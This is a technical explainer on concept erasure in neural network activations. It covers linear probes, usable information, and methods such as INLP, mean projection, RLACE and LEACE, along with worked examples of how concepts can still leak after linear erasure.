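# Does removing information from a model's activations change what the model does?

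## Hidden states, probes and the two senses of removal

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for editing a neural network's internal states so that a classifier can no longer find some property of the input in them, such as the gender of the person a biography describes, the part of speech of a word, or whether a statement is a lie. Fairness researchers use it in the hope that a model will stop treating men and women differently once its internal states no longer carry information about gender. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, use erasure as an experiment. They remove a property, run the rest of the network and see what changes.

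Both uses rest on an easily overlooked inference that if a classifier can't find gender in the model's internal states, the model's outputs no longer depend on gender. The classifier's failure describes only the states and the classifier, so whether the outputs still depend on gender has to be measured separately.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, for every position in the sequence, it computes a list of numbers called the activation, or hidden state, written h. In BERT, an older Google language model used in many erasure experiments, h has 768 numbers.

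A layer doesn't overwrite the activation it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the rule, which (leaving out some rescaling) comes to this:

activation after the layer = activation before it + output of attention + output of the MLP

The running sum at a position is its residual stream. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. In a model that writes text from left to right, each position can receive information from itself and all earlier positions, so a concept that enters at one word may be present at a dozen later positions after a few layers.

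### Reading a concept out and projecting it away

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations. To train a linear probe, a researcher runs labeled inputs through the frozen network, collects the activations h at one layer, and fits weights W and an offset b so that Wh + b predicts the label with as little error as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, W is a single direction w, and the probe predicts yes when w·h + b is positive. The probe's accuracy on new inputs is meaningful only when compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Even high accuracy shows only that the concept can be read from the activations, and later layers may never use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found no correlation between how well a probe predicts a property and how much the model relies on it.

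The simplest eraser uses the probe's own direction. Scale w to length 1 and compute

h′ = h − (h·w)w

The product h·w measures how far h extends along w, and the formula subtracts that much. For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then h·w = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and h′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no extent along w, since h′·w = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the part of h perpendicular to w is unchanged.

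After this edit, the old probe's score is always b, so it gives the same answer for every input. This happens whatever else h′ contains, so the old probe's failure is not evidence that the concept is gone. The informative check is to train a new probe from scratch on the edited activations. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes its own erasure method, measures leakage this way, comparing a new nonlinear probe's test accuracy with that of a majority guess.

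### Erasure as a fact about information

An edit achieves informational erasure when newly trained probes of a stated kind predict the concept no better than a constant guess. Probes of another kind may still predict it better than that.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the dependence explicit. Fix a family V of permitted predictors. Let H(Z) be the lowest expected loss that a member of V can reach when it predicts the concept Z without seeing the activation, and H(Z|h) the lowest it can reach after seeing it, with loss measured as the negative log of the probability given to the true label. The usable information is the difference:

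I_V(h → Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

For a concept that splits the inputs evenly, the best guess without the activation has a log loss of one bit. A probe that always gives the right answer with full confidence has zero loss, so the activation holds one bit of usable information. If the best probe in V still has a loss of one bit, the activation holds no usable information *for V*. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, I(h; Z), which ignores how hard the decoding is. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but almost no usable information for anyone who can't break the cipher.

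*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely used eraser, builds on this idea and calls it guardedness. Activations guard a concept against V when no predictor in V can beat a constant guess. Linear guardedness is the case where V contains only linear predictors. Most erasure methods offer a guarantee of about this strength. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven earlier methods and found that three had guarantees against all linear predictors and one against all quadratic predictors, while others depended on a particular choice of function.

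The strictest definition of removal is I(h′; Z) = 0, full statistical independence between the edited activations h′ and the concept Z, which *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) takes as its definition of perfect erasure. *MUtE* (2026) points out that a function sending every input to the same constant satisfies this definition but destroys all other information too. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) therefore also require the edited activations to keep as much information about the originals as independence allows. They add that if the content worth keeping is correlated with the concept, no eraser can keep all of it and remove the concept completely.

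### Erasure as a fact about behavior

Behavioral erasure means that the model's outputs no longer vary with the concept after the edit. People who worry about bias or deception usually want this kind of erasure. Researchers measure it in at least three ways, which can give different results.

One measure is a drop in task performance. Elazar and colleagues delete a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations and count how many fewer words the model then predicts correctly. This is a sensible test of whether the property was useful for the task, but a poor test of whether the outputs have stopped depending on it. Accuracy can fall because the edit damaged other information, and it can hold steady while individual outputs change. For example, a hiring model that stops favoring men might be exactly as accurate as before. Elazar and colleagues also compare the model's whole probability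 distribution over words before and after the edit. This detects changes that accuracy misses, but it still doesn't show whether the new outputs vary with the property.

Another measurement changes only the concept in the input and checks whether the output changes. For example, replacing one cuisine with another in a restaurant review shouldn't change the predicted sentiment. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this ideal "counterfactual invariance". Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the concept had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. A model f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. This measurement best matches the plain meaning of behavioral erasure, but the pairs of inputs can be hard to produce. Rewriting a document so that only its sentiment changes is much harder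 than swapping a word.

The remaining measurement does not require pairs. It tests whether outputs are statistically independent of the concept across a population. If the concept is gender, independence means that women and men, as groups, receive the same distribution of predictions. Independence of this kind is called demographic parity in the fairness literature.

Parity can hold while counterfactual invariance fails completely. Let the concept y be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let u be an unrelated fair coin, and let a model output 1 exactly when y and u differ. The model outputs 1 for half the inputs with y = 1 and half the inputs with y = 0, so parity holds exactly. But changing y in any single input flips the output. Invariance can also hold while parity fails. Veitch and colleagues discuss predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review, where genre shouldn't affect the prediction.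 If comedies in the data earn higher ratings, a good predictor that ignores genre itself will still rate comedies higher on average. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) describes invariance as a causal condition on individuals and parity as a purely probabilistic condition on groups.

### Two copies of one bit

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the smallest example in which the information in a model's activations and the model's behavior do not change together. The activation holds a binary concept y twice, h = (y, y). The model's task is to output y, which it does by reading the first number. There are 100 inputs, 50 with y = 1 and 50 with y = 0, and the model gets all of them right before any edit.

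Suppose the probe also uses only the first number, so w = (1, 0). Projecting w out leaves h′ = (0, y). The model now outputs 0 every time and gets 50 right, as does the old probe. A refitted probe uses the second number and gets 100 right. By the definitions above, behavioral erasure is complete, because the output is 0 whatever y is, but informational erasure has failed entirely.

If the probe had used the second number instead, projecting it out would leave h′ = (y, 0). The old probe's accuracy would drop to 50%, but a refitted probe would reach 100% and the model would stay at 100%. A researcher who looked only at the old probe and the model would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use y, when y is the only information it uses.

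The example requires a probe that relies mainly on one copy of y. A probe that weighted both equally would have w = (1/√2, 1/√2), and projecting out that direction would remove both copies, leaving (0, 0). No probe could then recover y, and the model would again always output 0. A model that uses only a third number in the activation, unrelated to y, fills the last cell of the table, because deleting both copies of y doesn't change its outputs.

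| | Outputs change after the edit | Outputs stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Information about y still present** | Delete the copy the model reads: (0, y) | Delete the copy it ignores: (y, 0) |
| **Information about y gone** | Delete both copies: (0, 0) | Delete both copies in a model that reads neither |

There is evidence of this kind of duplicate storage in BERT. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, had already given a version of the argument in which the probe learns one copy of a sentence's structure and the model uses the other. To test for redundancy, they cut each of BERT's 768-number activations into two halves and estimated how much information each half held about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. In the original model, the halves held 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits),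 and the whole activation held 2.7. If the halves had carried separate information, the whole would have held about 4.8, so most of the information about depth was in both halves. The exact figures deserve some caution because they are neural-network estimates of a quantity that is hard to estimate, but the overlap is large.

### When missing information does settle the matter

There is one inference from information to behavior that holds as a theorem. If the model computes its output from the edited activations h′ and from nothing else that carries the concept, then the output can't hold more information about the concept than h′ does:

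I(output; Z) ≤ I(h′; Z)

This is the data-processing inequality, and *LEACE* offers it as the reason to expect erasure to work. If the right-hand side is zero, so is the left, but the converse does not hold, as the edit that left (0, y) shows.

The theorem guarantees independence across a population but not counterfactual invariance. In the coin example, let v be 1 exactly when y and u differ, and suppose an eraser leaves only v. Then v has zero mutual information with y, but if a model outputs v, flipping y still flips its output. Veitch and colleagues call this sort of case unusual, and it probably is, but an independence test won't detect it.

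Even that requires strong conditions. The edit has to remove all the information, including any that a linear probe can't detect. Suppose the activation holds u in one place and v in another. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5) whether y is 0 or 1, and no linear probe beats guessing. An MLP can recover y without error by checking whether u and v differ, and every later layer contains an MLP. Xu and colleagues make the general point that computation can create usable information for a weak reader, even though it can't create mutual information. *LEACE* accordingly claims that a guarded concept is inaccessible to the model only if the family of probes is expressive enough relative to the model. The paper also notes that, in the worst case, a network could hold a concept in a form as hard to decode as a cipher. No number of failed probes can therefore prove that erasure is complete, though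 a successful one can refute it.

The edit must also cover every route to the output. An eraser applied at the last token of a sentence leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, so attention in the next layer can bring the concept back from them. Erasing the concept at each position separately isn't enough either. If u is stored at one token and v at another, no probe of either position alone will find the concept, but attention can combine the two and recover it.

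Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, show a visual cue's influence spreading across locations in image classifiers. They ran each network on a picture and on a matched copy without a cue such as the water behind a bird. At successive layers, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run. In early layers, this reversed most of the cue's effect on the prediction. In later layers, the difference between the two runs spread beyond that location, but the replacement still worked. In even deeper layers, it stopped working because the cue's influence had moved to locations where the activations weren't replaced.

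Finally, information is zero only relative to a particular distribution of inputs. Suppose the coin u is fair in the data used to fit the eraser but comes up 0 in 90% of cases after deployment. Then v matches y 90% of the time, so an edit that left no information about y in the fitting data now leaves v a good predictor of y. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the usual estimates of usable information assume that the fitting and test data follow the same distribution. An eraser can break that assumption even if the inputs stay the same, because an edit at one layer shifts the activations at every later layer. When *LEACE* erases a concept throughout a network, it therefore fits an eraser for each layer in order, using activations that the earlier edits have already changed.

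## How linear erasure methods work and what they guarantee

Projecting out one probe's direction often leaves enough information for a second probe to detect the concept. The earliest method below therefore trains more probes and removes the directions they find. Later methods use class means and covariances to calculate which directions to remove, and a theorem gives the exact conditions under which this prevents every linear probe from detecting the concept.

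### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes the probe's one direction.

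The next classifier is trained on the projected activations, and the process stops when a new classifier is no more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Researchers often fix the number of rounds in advance instead. Each round removes one dimension for a yes-or-no concept and up to one dimension per class for a concept with several classes.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on GloVe vectors, an older representation that gives each word a fixed list of 300 numbers. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. Removing information across a whole dataset also doesn't guarantee removing it within each subset. For example, gender might be unpredictable across all professions but still predictable among nurses. In their fairness experiments,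 Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

INLP needs many rounds because the direction that best predicts a concept usually differs from the direction that must be removed to hide it. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and s the covariance between the activations and the label. A least-squares probe points along Σ⁻¹s, but Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, prove that after removing s alone, every such probe would do no better than a constant guess. INLP removes Σ⁻¹s instead, which usually leaves part of s in the activations, so it needs another round.

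### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain the same problem geometrically in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. INLP's usual classifier is a support vector machine, which places its boundary using the points closest to the other class. Most of the data lies further back and doesn't affect the direction INLP removes, so the two classes can remain well separated after the projection.

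Their alternative, mean projection, uses all the points. For a concept with two classes, it projects out the difference between the class means, which makes the means equal. A concept with n classes requires removing n − 1 directions. The method isn't iterative, so it needs no stopping rule. In their experiments on gender in GloVe, one projection was as effective as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP.

INLP scored better than mean projection on some measures of the edited vectors. For example, similarities between its vectors correlated better with human ratings of word similarity (0.489 against 0.373). But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections after mean projection, so INLP's extra rounds apparently changed the vectors in ways that had little to do with gender.

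The gap is much wider for concepts with many classes. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erased three grammatical properties from BERT, with 41, 45 and 12 classes. INLP used 779, 765 and 240 projections, while mean projection used one per class. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so INLP's 779 directions can't all be linearly independent.

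### RLACE

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues treat erasure as a game between a predictor and an eraser. The predictor θ tries to make the loss small, and the eraser P, an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions, tries to make it large:

min over θ, max over P: average loss of predicting Z from θ·(Ph)

The researcher chooses k beforehand, ideally the smallest value that brings the loss up to that of a constant guess.

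With squared loss, the game's exact solution is to remove s. For a yes-or-no concept, s is a multiple of the difference between the class means, so the solution is mean projection. With the logistic loss normally used for classification, they found no exact solution. The set of projections is also awkward to search, because the average of two projections usually isn't a projection. Their practical method, RLACE, searches a larger set that includes such averages. It alternates gradient steps for the predictor and the eraser, then converts the result into a true projection.

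RLACE's adversarial training doesn't converge smoothly, so the last eraser may not be the best. In the GloVe experiment, the researchers froze the eraser after every 1,000 batches and refitted a probe to its output until the probe stopped improving. They kept the eraser that left the probe with the highest loss. Removing one dimension with RLACE brought gender accuracy close to 50%, while accuracy was still above the majority rate after INLP removed 20.

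*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) proposes a more general editing method. It keeps INLP's cycle of fitting a probe, editing the activations and refitting, but replaces each projection with a gradient step that makes the concept harder to predict. These alternating steps amount to the same game between a predictor and an eraser. With a single concept and the same family of projections, its objective becomes RLACE's.

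### When every linear probe fails

*LEACE* proves that the following conditions are equivalent:

- The activations linearly guard the concept, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss (squared error and log loss are both convex).
- Every class has the same mean activation.
- The covariance between the activations and the labels is zero.

To see why equal means are enough, take any linear predictor f(h) = Wh + b and any convex loss L. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Applied within class z, whose mean activation is m_z, it gives

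average of L(f(h), z) over class z ≥ L(Wm_z + b, z)

If every class has the same mean m, the right-hand side is the loss from always predicting Wm + b, so the predictor does no better than a constant.

The converse is easiest to see for a yes-or-no concept and logistic loss. The best constant guess gives each input the probability p, the share of positive labels. At that guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights is the average of (p − Z)h, which equals −Cov(h, Z). If the covariance isn't zero, moving the weights slightly in its direction lowers the loss below that of the best constant guess. The last equivalence holds because the covariance between h and the indicator for class j equals the frequency of class j times the difference between m_j and the overall mean. This is zero for every class exactly when all the class means are equal.

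An affine eraser, h′ = Ph + b, therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when P maps every column of Cov(h, Z) to zero. With n classes, those columns span at most n − 1 dimensions. Mean projection meets this condition, so it achieves linear guardedness, although the method predates the proof.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn, however, that a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of its points and leave the classes easy to separate. This is compatible with the guarantee, which covers loss, not accuracy. Suppose an activation is a single number. In class A it is 1 for 90% of inputs and −9 for the rest, and in class B the signs are reversed. Both means are 0, so the activation is linearly guarded, yet a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of inputs correctly. Training with log loss wouldn't produce this classifier, because the rare large errors would add too much to the loss.

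The same caveat matters for fairness. Linear guardedness ensures that every linear score has the same average in each group, but if a threshold turns the score into a decision, 90% of one group could still pass and only 10% of the other. Haghighatkhah and colleagues suggest replacing the mean with a multidimensional median to reduce the effect of outliers, but computing one in hundreds of dimensions is so slow that they recommend the mean.

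Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that in BERT, either mean projection or LEACE cut a probe's accuracy on 41 grammatical relations from about 75% to 14.3%, close to the 11.4% from always guessing the most common relation. The theorem doesn't rule out this gap, because it concerns loss rather than accuracy and because means estimated from one sample never exactly match those of another.

### LEACE

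Many erasers satisfy the condition, including one that sends everything to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine eraser that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. The formula is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where

- μ is the mean activation, so h − μ is the activation after centering;
- W = (Σ^½)⁺ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated;
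- P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of W Cov(h, Z), the whitened directions that covary with the concept;
- W⁺ reverses the whitening (⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which still works if the activations don't vary in some directions).

The formula, read from right to left, centers and whitens the activation, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it. The method doesn't use gradient descent, so it needs no stopping rule. It uses only means and covariances, which a program can accumulate in a single pass over the data.

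For a yes-or-no concept, the comparison with the earlier methods is simple. Assume that the activations have mean zero, let δ be the difference between the class means, and let w = Σ⁻¹δ be the direction of a least-squares probe. Then:

- one round of INLP gives h − w(w·h)/(w·w);
- mean projection gives h − δ(δ·h)/(δ·δ);
- LEACE gives h − δ(w·h)/(w·δ).

INLP uses the probe's direction both to measure the concept and to subtract it, and mean projection uses δ for both. LEACE measures with the probe and subtracts along δ. Subtracting along δ makes the class means equal, and measuring with the probe keeps the edit small.

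*LEACE* reports an experiment on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a linear classifier more accurate than always guessing the most common tag.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation (x₁, x₂) comes from one of two equally common classes, with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Across both classes together, each coordinate has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. Only the mean of x₁ differs between the classes, but x₁ and x₂ are correlated.

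Mean projection is an orthogonal projection that sets x₁ to 0. Its mean squared change is the average of x₁², which is 2. LEACE instead replaces x₁ with x₂/2, the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂. Its mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Both edits make the class means equal, because x₂, and therefore x₂/2, averages 0 in both classes.

INLP does badly here. A least-squares probe points along (2, −1), because a high x₂ suggests that part of x₁ is unrelated to the class. Projecting this direction out moves the class means to ±(0.2, 0.4), which are closer together but still different. If each class has a normal distribution, the best linear classifier's accuracy falls from 92% to 61%. INLP therefore needs a second round, which removes the only dimension left.

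| Edit | New activation | Class means | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, (2x₁ + 4x₂)/5) | ±(0.2, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | equal | 4 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | equal | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | equal | 1.5 |
| Oracle LEACE | (x₁ − 1, x₂) or (x₁ + 1, x₂), depending on the class | equal | 1 |

EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, describes the variant in the last row. It subtracts from each activation the part that a regression on the label would predict, so it needs the correct label for every input at run time.

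Mean projection and LEACE give the same guarantee in this example but can have different effects on a model. A frozen model that reads only the first coordinate receives a constant 0 after mean projection and x₂/2 after LEACE, so its outputs still vary only after LEACE. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) shows that if a researcher retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without regularization (a penalty on large weights), every projection that removes the same directions leads to the same predictions. Here, both edits preserve x₂, and the new classifier can rescale it. With regularization, or with a frozen model, the predictions generally differ.

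Holstege and colleagues use this freedom in an eraser called SPLICE (SPLINCE in later papers), which guards the concept without changing the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. If the task label covaries equally with x₁ and x₂, SPLICE outputs (x₂, x₂), whereas LEACE would halve the first coordinate's covariance with the task. SPLICE preserves this covariance but changes the activations more than LEACE does, with a mean squared change of 2. It works only if the directions that covary with the task are distinct from those that covary with the concept.

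### Steering as a special case

Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding or removing a direction in its activations while it runs. To suppress a concept, the standard method takes the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, scales it to a unit vector s, and replaces each activation h with h − (h·s)s. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix (every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated).

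The recipe is also equivalent to mean projection, so it still guarantees linear guardedness if the covariance assumption fails. It loses only the guarantee that the edit is as small as possible. In the two-dimensional example, where the assumption fails, it makes a change of 2 instead of 1.5. Gaintseva and colleagues also consider the edit h − 2(h·s)s, which subtracts twice as much and so reverses the concept's covariance with the activations instead of removing it.

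Another reason to steer with the mean difference δ is that a researcher rarely knows which direction the model uses to read a concept. In a post on difference-in-means edits, EleutherAI proves that any linear predictor that beats a constant guess must have weights with a positive inner product with δ. Adding a positive multiple of δ therefore raises every such predictor's score for the concept. Steering along a trained probe's direction doesn't guarantee this. In the example above, δ is (2, 0) and the probe's direction is (2, −1). A model could read the concept along (1, 3), which has a positive inner product with δ. But its inner product with the probe's direction is 2 − 3 = −1, so steering along the probe would lower the model's reading of the concept.

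### Concept scrubbing

Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* also introduces, erases a concept at every layer:

1. Run a labeled dataset up to the first layer and fit LEACE to the activations there.
2. Apply that eraser immediately.
3. Pass the edited activations to the next layer, fit a new eraser to the result, and continue to the last layer.

Fitting all the erasers to one run of the unedited model and switching them on together is simpler, but it can fail because each edit changes the activations in every later layer. Suppose two parts of the second layer both write the concept, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). In the unedited model, the class means differ by (1, 1), and an eraser fitted there might project out that direction. If the edit in the first layer disables the part that writes along (1, 0), the means now differ by (0, 1). Projecting out (1, 1) then leaves a difference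 of (−0.5, 0.5), which a new probe can find. An eraser fitted after the first edit would have removed (0, 1) instead.

Fitting erasers to the layers in sequence takes more storage or more computation. Saving every activation between layers took up to 500 gigabytes in the *LEACE* experiments, which removed part-of-speech information from language models with up to 30 billion parameters. Recomputing the activations avoids this storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

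LEACE can lengthen activations, which an orthogonal projection never does. At some layers in early experiments, the activations grew until the model produced invalid numbers. Blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise increase fixed this. The blend keeps the guarantee because any weighted average of two matrices that map Cov(h, Z) to zero also maps it to zero.

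INLP isn't practical for this purpose. According to *LEACE*, it damages other information so much that applying it at several layers reduces a transformer's output to gibberish.

### When a probe learns the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that problems with concept removal start with the probe. Probes were already well known to use features correlated with the concept when those features improve accuracy. They prove that a probe may use such features even when accuracy doesn't improve.

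The setting favors the probe because some coordinates of the activation carry only the concept, the others carry only the task, and the concept coordinates predict the concept perfectly. But a maximum-margin classifier also places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. If the task coordinates happen to predict the concept at those points too, giving them some weight widens the margin.

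Four points are enough to show this. Let each activation be (t, c), where the sign of t is the task label and the sign of c is the concept. The points are (1, 1), (−1, 3), (1, −3) and (−1, −1). A probe that uses only c classifies the concept correctly at every point, and the nearest points are at distance 1 from its decision boundary. A probe that weights t and c equally also does, but all four points are at distance 1.41 from its boundary, so training favors it.

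Projecting out this second probe changes the first coordinate from t to (t − c)/2. A task classifier that used only t, and so didn't depend on the concept, now gives different scores for different values of c. Its input is also 0 for two of the four points, so it can no longer classify them. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the activation.

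They then tested INLP on classifiers that didn't use the concept, which they made by training on data in which the concept never varied. In one dataset, the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". An ideal eraser would not affect such a classifier, but INLP reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing whenever the task and the concept were correlated. On two Twitter datasets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

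Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset where the two labels agreed in 80% of cases, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the round when task accuracy first dropped, which was more than before INLP. A drop in accuracy after INLP is therefore poor evidence that the original model used the concept.

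The proofs cover maximum-margin probes on fixed activations, but the failures also appear in experiments without those assumptions. Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with adversarial training, which trains the network against a probe, and conjecture that all probe-based removal has these problems.

Part of this criticism does not apply to mean projection and LEACE, because neither depends on which points lie near a boundary. In the four-point example, the class means are (0, 2) and (0, −2). Both methods remove only the c direction and leave t unchanged.

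Erasure is harder when the task and the concept are correlated. If (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are three times as common as the other two points, the class means become ±(0.5, 1.5). Any linearly guarding eraser must then remove the direction (1, 3), and everything that survives is a multiple of 3t − c. A frozen classifier that used only t now uses (3t − c)/4 after LEACE and t − c/3 after SPLICE, so both methods make it depend on c. SPLICE preserves the full covariance with the task label, while LEACE reduces it by a quarter.

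A better eraser could not avoid this, because the original score, t, is correlated with the concept, and linear guardedness requires every linear score to be uncorrelated with it. The score therefore has to change, and in this example an eraser can keep any information about t only by mixing in enough c to cancel the correlation. Kumar and colleagues propose, as a basic check, that erasure should never make a classifier start using a concept it had ignored. Here, an eraser that guarantees linear guardedness can pass that check only by removing all the information the classifier uses.

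## What can still be recovered after a linear probe fails

Linear guardedness makes the class means equal, which stops a linear probe from beating a constant guess. But two classes with the same mean can still be arranged differently around it. A nonlinear probe can detect this difference, and in some cases the model's own output layer can too. Even a linear probe can detect it if the probe is also given another fact about the input.

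### The exclusive-or case

In an example with four equally common activations, the concept is present at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the signs differ, and absent at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where they match. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the activations have no covariance with the label. LEACE and mean projection therefore leave all four points unchanged.

A linear probe trained with log loss ends up with zero weights and gives every point a probability of 50%. A network with two hidden units gets every point right. The units compute

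a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

and their sum is the distance between the two coordinates, which is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A threshold at 1 gives 100% accuracy.

The linear probe's loss is at chance level. A line that cuts off the corner (1, −1) would classify three of the four points correctly, but training with log loss doesn't produce that line.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a similar four-point example in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. The paper's proposed eraser moves one group's points exactly onto the other's, so no probe of any kind can tell the groups apart.

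In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues linearly erased gender from GloVe and BERT activations. They then trained kernel classifiers, which apply a linear classifier to a fixed nonlinear transformation of the input. These still identified gender with over 99% accuracy.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a similar gap in four image models. They used LEACE to erase facial attributes from the models' activations on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photos. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On the photos used to fit the eraser, linear probes scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photos, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the model, and MLPs averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

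### An output layer with more than two classes

The papers that introduced INLP and amnesic probing implied that a linear output layer couldn't recover an erased concept. Such a layer computes a score, or logit, for each class as a linear function of the activation. After linear erasure, each logit has the same average whether or not the concept is present.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) point out in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that this is true of the logits but not of the classifier's answer. The classifier chooses a class by comparing the logits, usually after a softmax turns them into probabilities, and that step isn't linear.

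The same four points are enough to show the problem. Give an output layer four classes, one per quadrant, with the weight vectors

α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1)

for some positive α. At the point (1, 1), the logits are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. The softmax gives the first class a probability of

e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + 2 + e^(−2α))

which is 78% for α = 1 and 99.5% for α = 3. By symmetry, the other three points get their own quadrants' labels with the same confidence. Every logit averages 0 both with and without the concept. But the second and fourth labels occur only when the concept is present, so anyone who sees the predicted label knows the concept.

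The theorem generalizes this to any set of straight boundaries that divide the space into regions with one concept value each. This result is another case of nonlinear recovery, because two linear layers with a softmax between them form a small nonlinear network.

With two output classes, the leakage is limited. Suppose the concept splits the inputs evenly and no linear probe's accuracy exceeds 50% by more than ε. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a bound which implies that a linear yes-or-no classifier's rate of yes outputs can differ between the two groups by at most 2ε. LEACE doesn't guarantee this condition, because the condition concerns accuracy. In the four-point case, the best line is 75% accurate, so ε is 0.25. An output layer that used this line would output yes for half the points with the concept and none of those without it, which is the largest difference the bound allows.

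Bias in Bios is a dataset of short biographies labeled with gender and profession. After RLACE was used to remove gender information from BERT's activations on this dataset, linear probes identified gender at most 2 percentage points better than a majority guess. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart also leaked little about gender. Output layers with 2 to 64 classes were then trained together with a second classifier that guessed gender from the chosen class. Four to eight classes were enough for the second classifier to recover almost all the information about gender.

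Those output layers were trained to leak, and their classes didn't correspond to professions, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary profession classifier leaks this much. But it does mean we can't assume a last layer is safe just because it is linear. This includes the last layer of a language model, which has tens of thousands of possible output tokens.

### Hidden overall, readable within a task class

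A concept can also be undetectable across the whole dataset but easy to read among inputs with the same task label. This already happens in the correlated example used to discuss LEACE and SPLICE. Each activation is (t, c), where the sign of t is the task label and the sign of c is the concept. Once an eraser has made the activations linearly guarded, only multiples of 3t − c survive:

| Activation | Task label | Concept | Share of inputs | 3t − c |
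|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | positive | positive | 3/8 | 2 |
| (1, −3) | positive | negative | 1/8 | 6 |
| (−1, 3) | negative | positive | 1/8 | −6 |
| (−1, −1) | negative | negative | 3/8 | −2 |

Both concept groups average 0, so a linear probe that sees only this number fails. But if the task label is positive, a 2 means the concept is positive and a 6 means it is negative. A linear probe that also receives the task label is always right.

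He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, and they prove that linear erasure can't avoid it when a two-class task is correlated with the concept. Let q be the share of inputs in task class 1. Within each task class, let C be the covariance between the edited activation and the concept, r the share of inputs with the concept, and m the mean edited activation. If the overall covariance with the concept is zero, then

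(1 − q)C₀ + qC₁ = −q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)(m₁ − m₀)

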